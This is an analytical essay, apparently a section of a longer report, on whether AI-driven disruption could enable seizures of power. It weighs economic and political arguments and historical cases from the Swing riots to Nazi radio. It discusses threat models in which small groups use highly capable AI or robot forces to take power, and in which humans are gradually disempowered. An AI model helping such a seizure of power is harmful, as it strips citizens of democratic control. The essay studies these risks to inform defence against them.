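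Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital gets 40% of income, the government could raise at most 46% of GDP by taxing labour. If capital gets 90%, the limit falls to under 10%. A government in that position would have to tax capital or consumption, and would have much less to lose from a strike.

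The evidence on oil itself is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them more authoritarian. Perhaps many oil states would have been dictatorships even without oil.

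Norway is the usual counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes that it is a mineral-rich democracy that puts oil profits into a national fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and the United States is a democracy now, as its companies build advanced AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but no oil state has yet had a government that could do without people altogether. Most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay tax, and the country's soldiers and police are still Norwegians.

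*Resolving the automation paradox* also estimates that, in twelve industrialized economies, a technological change that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. The danger to democracy comes if workers own little of the capital that receives the rest of the income. So wages could rise for years while workers lost bargaining power, and a government that watched only living standards would miss that loss.

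The comparison with oil gives little support to the upheaval view. Oil money has often helped rulers stay in office by paying for security forces and public benefits. If AI revenue worked the same way, it might reduce unrest while making the government less accountable.

### Why AI may spread slowly

The best-known version of the absorption view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they think people can stay in control of it without drastic measures and its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

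They get this timescale by separating steps that many forecasts treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and organizations then adopt the products, and only later reorganize their work to make full use of them. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A model that passes a law exam still has to become a tool that law firms trust, and the firms then have to decide who checks its work and who is liable for its mistakes.

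If effects arrive over decades, workers can retrain and voters can change governments several times before the disruption is complete. The shock would then be too slow to fit the upheaval view, at least in countries with working elections. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe the median outcome they expect and attach no probabilities to it. Carvalho described an unlikely extreme, so both accounts could be right.

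Narayanan was still defending this position in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), but he has been clear about its limits. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is a reasonable answer on jobs but less reassuring about coups, because the plotters Forethought describes might need only a few extremely capable systems in a laboratory, and no change in the wider economy.

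In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They apply this to criminals and terrorists, but it may also be true of some usurpers. A general who wants loyal robots has to wait for an army to buy them, and armies adopt technology slowly and cautiously. Someone with exclusive access to a powerful hacking system depends less on other people adopting AI. Slow adoption therefore protects a country better against some of the dangers Forethought describes than against others.

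The usual brakes on deployment would also protect less if governments decided to hurry. In the Capitalisn't episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, an interviewer asked whether a race with China and closer ties between the government and technology companies could together overwhelm them. Narayanan replied that this was "absolutely something to worry about".

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to misuse is resilience, which means improving a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their computer systems. They prefer this to emergency declarations and executive orders, which bypass the normal checks and could permanently expand government power. But resilience requires legislatures to pass laws and agencies to work together, and they admit that the American federal government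 is bad at both. A country that can't adapt through ordinary politics is more likely to turn to emergency powers. On the upheaval view, this is one of the ways a seizure of power would begin.

### Why rich democracies may hold

The political scientist Carles Boix gives a more directly political reason for optimism. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, argues that a democracy survives when people who lose elections accept the result. They do so if living with elections is worth more to them than imposing a dictatorship, after counting the cost of imposing it. In symbols, a group accepts democracy when

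D > A − C,

where D is what the group expects to gain under democracy, A is what it would gain under a dictatorship that favoured it, and C is the cost of setting one up.

Inequality makes dictatorship more attractive to the rich, because poorer voters want to tax them more. Economic growth makes it less attractive, since an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty. Boix expects AI to raise both average income and inequality in advanced economies, and thinks the benefits of higher income will probably outweigh the effects of inequality there.

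Elections can also correct the problem. When a new technology hurts enough voters, politicians who want to keep their jobs may pay for retraining, raise benefits or restrict the technology. Boix calls this re-equilibration, and says it works only if the shock is "not too abrupt or large" and politicians still answer to voters. He has doubts about the second condition. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012. Companies that employ few people may also resist paying for schools and training they no longer need.

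He is much less hopeful about poorer countries, which have less money to cushion a shock and may lose factories if robots make it cheaper to produce goods near customers in rich countries. He also expects AI to strengthen existing authoritarian governments through surveillance and propaganda. Huntington might have made a similar forecast, since both men expect a given technology to do more political damage where institutions are weak.

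Boix's condition also shows how the capability view could undermine his optimism. Suppose a wealthy group values democracy at 60, a friendly dictatorship at 100 and the cost of imposing one at 50. Dictatorship then nets 50, so the group accepts elections. If AI police and soldiers cut the cost to 30, dictatorship nets 70 and the group prefers it, even though democracy still gives the group 60. Boix mentions that governments may someday have robot police, but his optimism about rich countries rests mainly on income and elections.

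### The income threshold

The main evidence that rich democracies survive is their historical record. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), studied political regimes between 1950 and 1990. They found little sign that growing richer turns dictatorships into democracies. But once a country had become a democracy, a higher income made it much more likely to stay one. No democracy had broken down in a country with income per head above $6,055 in 1985 prices, the level in Argentina shortly before its coup of 1976.

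Boix reports the same pattern over a longer period. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half were in countries with an income per head below $2,500 in 1996 dollars, and a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000.

Przeworski and Limongi's rich democracies survived for a combined 736 years without a breakdown, but that record doesn't rule out a real risk. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that never happens in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 0.4% a year, or roughly an 18% chance of a breakdown in any one country over 50 years. The real risk may well have been far lower.

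Recent backsliding is a more direct challenge. V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political institutions, no longer classed Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, although Hungary's income was well above Boix's threshold. Turkey's income was also well above the threshold, and in March 2025 a court there jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the president's strongest rival, on the day his party held a vote to choose him as its presidential candidate.

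Whether these cases break the rule depends on what counts as a breakdown. Przeworski and Limongi asked essentially whether a government could lose an election and leave office. By that test, a country remains a democracy as long as voters can still remove the government, even if it has taken over the courts and most of the press. V-Dem also considers how fair the contest is, so it can record a breakdown earlier. The safest reading is that the pattern still holds fairly well for sudden coups in rich democracies, but much less well when elected leaders remove checks one at a time. This is a serious gap because presidents and prime ministers are among the people AI would help most.

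A falling value of labour raises a different problem, because past data can't show how a country's high income affects its democracy when most people no longer earn that income. In the twentieth century, countries usually became rich by having productive, educated workers, so we can't tell whether high incomes or the workers' bargaining power protected democracy. If income did, AI should make democracies safer, but if bargaining power did, AI could make a country richer while weakening its democracy.

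Boix considers a similar objection, that income might be a proxy for the lower inequality of the twentieth century. He replies that rich countries have eliminated most of the severe poverty that used to cause revolts. Over 90% of people in Europe and North America now have at least the income that someone at the 95th percentile there had in the early nineteenth century. He also cites research on countries since 1900 which found that a high level of development cancels the harm inequality does to democratic stability.

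Boix writes in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads* (2022), a later summary of his book, that incomes ten to fifteen times higher than at the start of industrialization should soften the political effects of automation. This is a good reason to expect fewer desperate people, but it doesn't show whether a government would keep holding fair elections once it no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or military service.

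### Where the views part

Four disputed points separate these views from the upheaval view.

| Disputed point | Upheaval view | Capability view | Disempowerment view | Absorption view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does disruption destabilize countries? | Yes | It can, but a coup doesn't require it | Not necessarily; prosperity may hide the loss of influence | Mostly where incomes are low or institutions weak |
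| Does instability bring seizures of power? | Yes | Sometimes, mainly by hurrying the use of AI | No seizure is needed | Rarely in rich democracies |
| Is AI's disruption fast enough? | Yes, it outpaces institutions | Speed matters mainly in laboratories and armies | A slow change is enough | Probably not; the largest effects take decades |
| Would a seizure last? | Yes, if AI replaces the usurper's supporters | Possibly without end | The loss could be permanent without a seizure | Less clear, though AI may strengthen existing dictators |

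Earlier technologies can help with the first point, because factories, printing and radio reached countries with very different institutions. If similar shocks led to reform in some places and revolution in others, institutions would matter at least as much as the technology, which would support both Huntington and Boix.

Past coups can show whether instability comes before seizures of power, and whether it still does in rich countries. They are weaker evidence about the capability view, because everyone who has seized power so far has needed human helpers. Even if no rich democracy had ever had a coup, we could infer little from that about a country whose army no longer relied on soldiers.

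The upheaval view holds only if AI disrupts work or public information faster than elections and new laws can respond. The capability view can hold even if only an army or a few companies move quickly and everyone else carries on as before. Slow change in offices would therefore count against the upheaval view but barely weaken the capability view.

Whether any of this would be an existential catastrophe depends most on whether a seizure of power would last, which is disputed. On both the upheaval and capability views, a usurper would keep power by replacing people with AI, though the views differ on how the usurper would take it. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be permanent for much the same reason. All three arguments become much weaker if governments will always need large numbers of human officials, soldiers and workers.

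## What industrialization did to political order

The long history of industrialization shows new technology changing how whole societies worked. It also shows why we should ask separately whether new machines caused unrest and whether anyone used the unrest to take power. In England around 1830, machines caused serious unrest, but the result was only that slightly more people could vote. In France and Russia, small groups took power after revolutions, but it is much harder to show that machines caused those revolutions.

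### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best-known machine-breakers are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed knitting frames and looms from 1811. Their riots are weak evidence of how mechanization affects politics, because in the same years war disrupted trade and bad harvests made bread expensive. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) cites research suggesting that the riots had many causes besides mechanization.

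England's largest wave of unrest began in Kent in August 1830. Over the following months, farm labourers burned haystacks, demanded money, attacked officials and broke threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing", and the unrest became known as the Swing riots.

Labourers spent the winter threshing grain by hand, beating it out of its husks, and earned up to half of their winter income this way. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. Farmers could use women and boys to run it, so it created no better jobs for the men it replaced.

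Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, ran the best test so far of whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one.

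That gap alone doesn't show that the machines were the cause, and it may even understate their effect, since farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying them. So Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrumental variable. The early machines were worth using only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, which held water and was hard to work. Parishes with heavy soil should therefore have had fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to how angry their labourers were.

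Compared with a parish that had no heavy soil, a similar parish with nothing else had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots. So each machine caused

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 extra riots.

This works only if soil affected riots solely through machines. Wheat-growing parishes might have had poorer labourers or a longer history of unrest. Caprettini and Voth found no link between heavy soil and poor relief, the share of farm workers or earlier riots. These checks help, but the poor-relief figures cover only 1,251 parishes, and newspapers recorded very few riots before the 1820s. A bad wheat harvest could also have hit wheat-growing parishes hardest in 1830, and data from earlier years would not show this.

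We can be much more confident that machines caused riots than about how many they caused. The estimate of 6.4 extra riots per machine looks far too high, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots and a simple comparison without the instrument gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine. Part of the explanation is probably that most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If advertisements captured about one machine in nine everywhere, each advertised machine represents nine machines, and the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine.

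Machines seem to have caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the closer half, each machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots as in the more distant half. The link between machines and riots was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. The soil instrument is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time, so these are simple correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive.

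In an article by the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said that someone will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry. Machines made unrest more likely, as did a poor harvest and the loss of common land.

The timing of the riots does not fit well with the absorption view, which is that people adjust when a technology takes decades to spread. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, farmers were slow to buy it before 1810, and the riots came 20 years after that. The change may have been sudden in individual villages. But for labourers far from a manufacturing town, having nowhere to go seems to have been a bigger problem than having too little time to adjust.

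### From riots to reform

Nobody used the Swing riots to take power. The labourers had no national organization and, as far as historians can tell, few political demands. Local forces could not cope, but the army obeyed its orders and ended the riots. A special commission sentenced 252 people to death, though most escaped execution. The Tory government fell in November 1830, at the peak of the riots, but it fell because it lost a vote in Parliament. The Whigs, aristocrats who favoured a limited extension of the right to vote, replaced it and continued the repression.

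The riots may still have changed the political order, if Acemoglu and Robinson are right that elites extend the vote when they fear revolt. A promise of higher wages might not be enough to prevent a revolt, because riots eventually end and employers could then break the promise, while the right to vote is harder to take back.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this theory on the general election of 1831, which was effectively a referendum on the Whigs' reform bill. The bill had just survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies and found that each extra riot raised the share of seats going to pro-reform candidates by about 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for how the constituency had voted before.

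Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised the average share from 42.9% in 1830 to 48.1%. The actual share in 1831 was 56.6%, so on this estimate the riots explain nearly two-fifths of the rise, somewhat less than the "about half" they report.

Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks, in Kent, as an instrument for the riots. The riots had spread along the roads from there, so places a longer walk away had fewer of them. With this instrument, the estimate rises to 2.5 points per riot, enough to explain the whole Whig gain. But places near Sevenoaks are also near London and the Channel, and their voters may have been more aware of that summer's revolution in France. When Aidt and Franck controlled for each constituency's latitude and longitude, the instrument became weak, although they still found an effect using a test designed for weak instruments.

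The most persuasive evidence for the link between nearby riots and the vote is that riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference, and that the constituencies about to have riots had not voted unusually in 1830.

Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize*, got a different result for the members of Parliament who voted on the bill in March 1831. Violence in towns had some influence on them, but violence in the countryside didn't, and peaceful campaigning was important. Both results could be right, because voters who lived beside burning haystacks had more reason to be afraid than politicians in Westminster. Together, the results suggest that fear of revolution was one of several causes of reform.

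The bill nearly failed even after the election. The House of Lords rejected it, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, offered to resign in May 1832. Unrest then spread through the towns of the Midlands and the north, and the king promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. The Reform Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

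Unrest had therefore spread political power a little more widely instead of concentrating it. Aidt and Franck think reform would have come without the riots, but not in 1832. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

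### France from revolution to self-coup

In France, the revolution of 1848 gave all adult men the vote but ended in a dictatorship. Crowds rose in Paris that February, much of the National Guard refused to defend King Louis-Philippe, and he abdicated. The new republic set up national workshops for the unemployed. When it moved to close them in June, thousands of workers rebelled, and soldiers killed well over a thousand of them.

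That December, voters chose Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon, as president by a huge majority. The constitution did not allow him a second consecutive term, and supporters of a change fell short of the required three-quarters majority in the National Assembly. On 2 December 1851, Louis-Napoleon dissolved the Assembly, and his police arrested its leading members. Troops under commanders he had chosen held Paris and put down risings in the provinces. He held a referendum under these conditions and announced that over 90% of voters had approved. A year later he made himself emperor, and he ruled until Prussia defeated him in 1870.

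The 1848 revolution helped Louis-Napoleon mainly by leaving few people willing to defend the republic. Many workers remembered the killings of June 1848. In 1850 the Assembly had taken the vote from about three million poorer men, and Louis-Napoleon promised to restore it. Many property owners feared that the left would win the elections due in 1852. He seized power more than three years after the worst street fighting.

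New technology probably had little to do with the revolution itself. Berger and Spoerer (2001), in *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848*, blame bad harvests and the slump that followed. They used past grain prices in 27 European countries to predict the next year's, and counted a shock when the actual price exceeded the prediction by more than two standard errors. Twenty-one of these countries had either a revolution or a hurried constitutional reform to prevent one, and 20 of those had suffered a price shock between 1845 and 1847. Of the other six, only Norway had suffered one.

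French wheat cost 59% more in 1847 than its average for 1838 to 1845. Poorer European households spent most of their income on food, so they bought less of everything else, and manufacturers lost orders. Bread was cheaper again by early 1848, but French manufacturing output fell by about 11% that year. Berger and Spoerer attribute between a quarter and a half of this fall to earlier grain prices. The revolution probably caused some of the rest. The historian Jonathan Sperber describes harvest failures, a recession and a banking panic that made one another worse.

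The main shock came from failed crops, and England, the most industrial of the 27 countries, had no revolution. Technology may have helped spread the trouble. Cheaper transport had drawn Europe's grain markets closer together, so high prices could pass more easily from one country to the next. Railway building also slowed in France and Germany when money ran short, which hurt mines and ironworks.

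Many historians put more weight on liberal ideas and outdated institutions. Berger and Spoerer accept that these mattered, but argue that slow-moving causes can't explain why so many countries had revolutions at the same time. Their evidence also has gaps. England only just missed their threshold for a shock, at 1.8 standard errors, and they could not find comparable prices for Ireland, where famine killed about a million people without causing a revolution.

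Berger and Spoerer may be right that grain price shocks triggered the revolutions of 1848, but those shocks can't explain what happened afterwards, because countries with similar shocks ended up with very different governments. The Belgian and Dutch governments conceded reforms and avoided widespread violence. In Prussia and Austria, monarchs with loyal armies dissolved elected assemblies within about a year. Berger and Spoerer found that repressive governments were no more likely than others to face a revolution, but the revolutions they faced were more likely to be violent.

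### Strikes by workers who were gaining

The people who cause unrest after a technological change may be those who benefit from it. In Sweden, the share of parishes connected to an electricity grid rose from under 5% in 1906 to over 40% in 1916. Swedish workers were already among the most strike-prone in the industrial world. Molinder and colleagues asked whether electricity made them strike more.

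One study examined a power line that the state built to join two large hydroelectric plants. Parishes between the plants got electricity because of their location, and before the line was built they did not have significantly more strikes than other parishes. After they were connected, the number of strikes rose by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%, relative to other parishes.

Strikes for higher pay rose by almost 10%, while strikes against layoffs and wage cuts rose by only about 3%. If workers had been resisting the new machines, most of the extra strikes should have been against layoffs and wage cuts. Strikes were most common in industries that needed more workers. Electricity also encouraged employers to buy expensive machinery, so they lost more money when work stopped.

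Nobody used these strikes to seize power, though Molinder and colleagues did not study how they affected national politics. Sweden gave most men the vote in 1909, and women first voted in a national election in 1921.

A rise in strikes during a technological transition can therefore mean that workers have become stronger. Whether AI would have this effect depends on whether employers still need people. If AI replaces most workers, as Carvalho and Kulveit and colleagues fear, its effects will be closer to the threshing machine's than to the electric motor's.

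### Russia and the disputed cause of 1917

Russia industrialized late and fast. By 1900, about a decade after its industry took off, it was the world's fourth-largest steel producer. Its factories stood mostly in a few major cities, which a Macmillan history textbook gives as one reason industrialization had explosive social effects. Mass strikes in 1905 forced Tsar Nicholas II to accept an elected parliament, the Duma. In 1907 he dissolved it and changed the electoral law in favour of landowners. In 1917, another wave of strikes ended his rule.

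Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on industrialization. Leopold Haimson argued in the 1960s that Russia's cities were heading for a crisis before the First World War. In his account, workers were becoming more radical, while educated Russians were growing apart from both the workers and the tsar's government. More than a million workers went on strike in the first seven months of 1914. Haimson revisited the question in a 2000 article, which McDonald (2011), in *Leopold Haimson*, lists among his later work.

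More optimistic historians reply that the economy was growing well and that Russia might have become a constitutional state without the war. In *Russia*, Maureen Perrie frames the debate as whether the war brought down the tsar or Russia's problems ran so deep that revolution was likely even in peacetime.

Comparing 1905 with 1917 suggests that the First World War was at least the immediate cause of the tsar's fall. In both years, he faced mass strikes in fast-growing industrial cities. In 1905 most of the army stayed obedient, and soldiers crushed a rising in Moscow that December. In February 1917, after two and a half years of war, soldiers in the capital joined the crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. Industrialization helps explain why so many discontented workers lived near the centre of government, but not why the soldiers stopped obeying orders to shoot them.

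The October Revolution is the clearest example here of a small group benefiting from upheaval. Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023) describe it as a coup by a relatively small party, but "captured revolution" fits better because the Bolsheviks were outsiders. Their party then ruled until 1991. Russia supports the claim that upheaval can let a small group seize a state, but it is weak evidence that technology alone can produce enough upheaval for that.

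### What separated the cases

| | England, 1830–32 | France, 1848–51 | Sweden, 1906–21 | Russia, 1905–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of unrest | Machines, poverty and a bad harvest | Food prices, a slump and demands for reform | Workers' stronger bargaining position | Disputed: industrial growth or war |
| Work and relief | Poor relief; factory jobs for some | Workshops that the government soon closed | Growing industries | Factory jobs, then wartime shortages |
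| Route to reform | Parliament widened the vote | The Assembly narrowed the vote in 1850 | Parliament widened the vote | A weak Duma with an unequal vote |
| Army | Obeyed the cabinet | Obeyed the president against the Assembly | Stayed out of politics | Obeyed in 1905, mutinied in 1917 |
| Result | Slightly wider power | Self-coup | Much wider power | Captured revolution |

The evidence is best for alternative work, because Caprettini and Voth could compare thousands of parishes under the same government. It is weaker for relief. Berger and Spoerer note that England and the Netherlands spent far more per head on poor relief than other European countries, and neither had a violent revolution in 1848. But both countries also had liberal governments, so we can't tell which mattered more. The French workshops also show that a government can cause a revolt by taking relief away.

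A lawful route to reform can split a protest movement. Middle-class Englishmen got the vote from Parliament, so they had less reason to ally with rioting labourers. In France, the lack of a lawful route mattered most for the president, Louis-Napoleon, who was popular but could not legally stay in office. Term limits exist to stop leaders like him, but his coup showed that a rule can protect a democracy only if someone is able to enforce it.

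The army's choice decided the outcome in England, France and Russia, but an obedient army did not always protect the constitution. English soldiers obeyed a cabinet that answered to Parliament, but the president whom French soldiers obeyed was breaking the law. Forethought raises much the same problem when it worries about whether military robots should obey the law or the head of state.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

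Four countries are too few to estimate how often a technological transition leads to a seizure of power, especially when historians have reason to study the most dramatic cases. Suppose 40 countries industrialize and 30 of them have serious unrest. Small groups seize power in three of those 30, and in one of the 10 calm countries. The rate is 10% either way, so unrest made no difference. But someone who studied only the four seizures would find unrest before three of them, and might easily conclude that unrest was the cause.

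Choosing Russia as the late industrializer has the same problem. Sweden also industrialized late and fast and had a great many strikes, but its democracy grew stronger. Taking Sweden as the typical case would suggest that rapid industrialization is good for democracy.

Caprettini and Voth avoid this problem when they study unrest, because their data include the 86% of parishes that had no Swing riots. Berger and Spoerer also include countries without a revolution, but only six. Neither pair measured seizures of power. Comparisons between parishes also miss effects that a whole country shares. If riots in Kent had frightened every voter in England equally, Aidt and Franck would have found no difference between constituencies near the riots and those far away, even though the riots had changed the election.

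A better test would cover every country that industrialized, measure how quickly each did so, and count the seizures of power that followed. It would also have to separate the effects of industrialization from those of war, which is difficult because industrial countries fought two world wars within 50 years of Russia's first industrial boom. Interwar Germany would be as hard to interpret as Russia, because its industrial democracy collapsed after both a lost war and a depression.

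## What printing, radio and the mobile internet did to political order

The upheaval view expects AI to disrupt public information as well as work. The closest precedents for disrupted information are printing, radio and the mobile internet, which changed how people got their news. All three helped weaken some established power. But a new medium can change what millions of people think without changing who governs them, so studies that measure votes, trust or violence are only indirect evidence about seizures of power.

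### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first movable-type press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, and the price of books eventually fell by about 85%. In 1517 Martin Luther, a monk and professor in Wittenberg, attacked the Church for abuses such as selling indulgences, which promised to reduce the punishment for sins. By 1520 his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies, and by 1600 much of northern Europe had broken with the pope.

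People could rebel against the Church without printing. In Bohemia, Jan Hus raised some of the complaints that Luther later made, and after a Church council had Hus burned in 1415, his followers fought off several crusades. Printing may still have helped Luther's rebellion spread further and faster.

In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. A simple comparison would be misleading because the Church was one of the printers' best customers, so presses clustered in cities with bishops, and those cities were slow to leave the Church. In an earlier version of the paper, Rubin (2012) adjusted for bishops, city size, location and other differences. After these adjustments, cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600, but there was no clear difference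 in 1530.

Rubin also used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Gutenberg's assistants and business partners kept the recipe for metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz in rough circles. If distance affected a city's religion only through printing, having a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published paper gives the 1600 figure as a minimum.

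An effect of 52 points is hard to believe when only about a third of German-speaking cities were Protestant by 1530. As with the threshing machines, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Mainz was also close to the most politically divided part of Germany, where no strong ruler could silence a preacher. Rubin partly addresses this by controlling for region, distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, and whether a city governed itself, but his instrument is weaker when he looks only at German-speaking cities.

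The number of printers in a city also seems to have mattered. Many cities had only one, and moving books between cities was extremely expensive, according to an LSE summary of research by Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold. In *Media, markets and institutional change*, they examined all known books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe between 1454 and 1600, and found that printers produced more Protestant material in cities where more firms were competing in 1517.

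Lively, open-minded cities might have attracted both printers and Protestants. To separate this from the effect of competition, *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) uses the deaths of printers, which changed the amount of competition for reasons that had little to do with local religion. The link between competition and content remained, and cities with more Protestant printing also changed their institutions more. A likely reason is that a city's only printer could live off orders from the bishop or the council and would avoid offending them, while a printer with several rivals had to print whatever sold.

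Pettegree and Hall doubt, in *Reformation and the Book*, that the German pattern applies elsewhere. Venice was one of Europe's greatest printing centres and stayed Catholic. Pettegree points out in *Print and the Reformation* that in countries hostile to the Reformation, a title page that helped buyers recognise a Protestant book could also endanger whoever sold or owned it. Presses seem to have hurt the Church most where nobody could control them.

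### Peasants, a prophet and the princes

In 1524 and 1525, peasants across much of southern and central Germany rose against their lords. Early in 1525, rebels meeting in Memmingen adopted the Twelve Articles, a list of demands that the furrier Sebastian Lotzer had drawn up with a local preacher. The rebels wanted villages to choose their own pastors, lords to give up serfdom, and everyone to have access to woods and streams. Printers published about 25 editions within months, so bands of rebels who had never met could make the same demands.

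The rebels had few horsemen and no joint command. Armies of princes and lords defeated them one band at a time and killed tens of thousands, perhaps as many as 100,000. Printing also helped the princes and lords. Luther first urged both sides to make peace, then published a pamphlet telling the princes to strike the rebels down.

A small group did take power in the city of Münster. In February 1534, Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism and believed the end of the world was near, won control of the city council in an election. Bernhard Rothmann, a popular preacher, had built support for their ideas with sermons and printed tracts. The new rulers expelled people who refused to be baptised again. Their prophet, a Dutch baker called Jan Matthys, died that April attacking the bishop's army, which was besieging the city. A young Dutch tailor, Jan van Leiden, took his place, dismissed the council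 and became king in September.

This is close to the scenario in the seizure argument. Newcomers with no army exploited a religious upheaval that printing had helped to spread, and one of them gained absolute power over a city. They controlled what people there could read by burning nearly every book except the Bible, and they smuggled out Rothmann's new tracts to start risings elsewhere. But those risings failed, and the bishop retook Münster in June 1535 with help from Catholic and Protestant princes, after about 16 months of Anabaptist rule.

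The lasting gains went to people who were already rulers. In 1525 Albert of Brandenburg, the elected head of the Teutonic Knights, became a Lutheran and turned the order's lands in Prussia into a duchy that his sons could inherit. That was close to a self-coup, since he broke the rules of the order he led. Kings in Sweden and England soon also took Church property. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands. Few of these rulers had controlled the presses that weakened the Church, but they had soldiers and a legal claim to govern.

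Sixty-seven years passed between Gutenberg's press and Luther's protest, and for most of that time the Church welcomed printing and used it to produce indulgences. This counts against the absorption view. Europe had two generations to get used to printing and still had an upheaval, so decades of quiet use were poor evidence that the danger had passed.

### German radio before and after January 1933

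Printing presses were cheap enough for a city to have several, but radio needed powerful transmitters, and a government could control all of them. The effect of this is easiest to see in Germany, because political control of its stations changed hands within a few years while the transmitters stayed in place.

German radio stations mostly avoided politics until 1929. That year the Nazis and other nationalists campaigned for a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War, and the government used radio to oppose them. It continued to broadcast in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. Nazi politicians had made only four broadcasts in the previous ten years. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933 they made 28, including 16 by Hitler.

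*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses each transmitter's position and power to predict radio reception in 958 districts. It then compares how the Nazi vote changed from one election to the next in districts with good and bad reception. Comparing changes removes the effect of anything about a district that stayed the same, such as its main religion.

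Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled it and increased the vote after Hitler took control. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933, instead of 43.9%. The 2.9-point difference in 1933 is about a quarter of the Nazis' gain since the November 1932 election.

Historians disagree about how much propaganda mattered, and some think historians in general have been too ready to believe the boasts of Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. The 1933 estimate may also count some of the effect of Nazi repression as an effect of radio. Reception was best in and around big cities, and in those weeks the Nazis were also arresting Communists, closing newspapers and attacking Social Democrats' meetings, which may have changed votes more in cities than in the countryside.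 The 1930 result doesn't have this problem, and a coincidence is less likely because the effect changed direction when the broadcasts did.

Hitler became chancellor through a deal among conservative politicians, not through radio. His party had no access to the airwaves, and its share of the vote had just fallen to 33.1%. The deal came during an economic crisis in which presidents and chancellors had come to rule by decree.

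Radio may have mattered more to whether Hitler's coalition won a majority in March 1933. His nationalist allies won 8%, which brought the coalition to just under 52%. If radio added 2.9 points to the Nazi vote and didn't change the allies' share, the coalition would have had about 49% without it. But the act that then let Hitler's government make laws without parliament needed two-thirds of the votes. Hitler, who by then controlled the police, got them by keeping Communist deputies out and winning over the Catholic Centre Party.

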